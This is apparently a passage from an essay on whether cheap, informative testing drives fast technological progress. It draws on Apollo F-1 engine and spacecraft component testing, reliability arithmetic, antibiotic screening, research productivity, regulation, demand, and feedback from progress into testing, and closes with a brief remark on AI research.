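NASA and its contractors could fly so few complete rockets because they tested the parts so heavily. Oefelein and Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993) counts about 3,200 full-scale tests in the development of the F-1, the first-stage engine. Violent pressure waves built up inside the engine in 20 of 44 early tests, and about 2,000 of the later tests were part of a programme to fix this. Engineers set off a small explosive charge in the running engine and measured how quickly the pressure settled. They learned much more from each test this way, because they did not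 have to wait for a dangerous wave to start by chance.

The spacecraft's parts went through a similar process. In *Testing to Ensure Mission Success*, Simpkinson reports more than 15,000 vibration and temperature tests by the end of 1969. For some components, more than a quarter of the units failed at first. Simpkinson estimates that these tests led NASA to fix about 65 potentially critical faults per flight before launch. The vehicles on the first six crewed missions still had about eight hardware failures each, but none endangered the crew or the mission.

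Engineers could combine test results for individual parts to estimate the reliability of the whole rocket. Von Braun gives 0.9999998 as an example of one part's reliability. A rocket with 50,000 such parts, all essential and failing independently, would have a 99% chance of working. Ten successful flights would have been far too few to demonstrate that reliability. But estimates from separate parts miss faults that arise when the parts work together, so NASA still needed some complete flights.

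Apollo ran many tests, but few of them were cheap. The government paid for new factories and test stands, and a large budget made up for the high price of each test. The goal was also a single rocket that worked, whereas the other cases mostly concern designs that people keep improving. Fast progress therefore does not strictly require cheap tests, though designers without Apollo's budget may have no other way to get enough useful results.

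In antibacterial drug discovery, by contrast, GlaxoSmithKline's huge protein screens cost little per compound but yielded no broad-spectrum candidate, so cheap tests are not enough for fast progress either.

### Other causes of slow progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It finds that across many industries, products and companies, research effort has risen substantially while productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

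If good ideas are running out, that is a rival to the testing explanation, but a count of researchers cannot show why each one achieves less. If testing a new chip became more expensive, researchers would test fewer ideas each, and their measured productivity would fall even if their ideas were just as good. In the complexity model, improvements become rarer even when the ideas and the cost of a test stay the same, because each new idea has to beat a better design. Measuring the number of tests and the share that succeed would help distinguish these explanations. If researchers run as many tests as before but fewer succeed, harder problems are the more likely cause, provided that the tests are as accurate as they were.

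Regulation can slow progress by making tests more expensive, and such cases support the testing explanation. For example, an aircraft maker that has to break a full-size wing structure pays more per test than one that can rely on simulation. But rules can also delay or forbid a design that has already passed every test, and cheaper testing would not prevent that.

Weak demand can stop improvement. The United States cut Saturn V production to 15 rockets and put two unused ones into storage. The design had worked, and the test stands already existed, but nobody needed more rockets of that size. Companies likewise left antibiotic development partly because good generic drugs were already cheap, so better screening tests might not have brought all of those companies back.

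### When progress pays for better tests

Fast improvement can also lead to better testing. A product that improves quickly sells well, and its makers can then spend more on laboratories and test equipment. Wilson and colleagues describe such a loop in solar power, where sales bring experience and lower costs, which attract more buyers and investment. A comparison of many technologies would then show good tests and fast progress together even if the progress came first.

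In some cases, the test came before the improvement, which helps to show which one led to the other. The Wrights built their wind tunnel when their gliders were failing, so success in the air did not pay for it. Scientists developed replicons before drug companies had any drug that acted directly on the hepatitis C virus.

Evidence is also stronger when a test becomes cheaper for reasons outside the field. Computers got faster and DNA reading got cheaper for reasons other than progress in car design or cattle breeding. Genetic gain in dairy cattle accelerated sharply, though some of the acceleration began before DNA tests. Car development, however, did not clearly speed up.

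AI research has no such separation, because better models both make experiments cheaper and bring in revenue to run more of them. Cheaper experiments and faster progress would therefore appear together at a company such as Anthropic, whichever came first.
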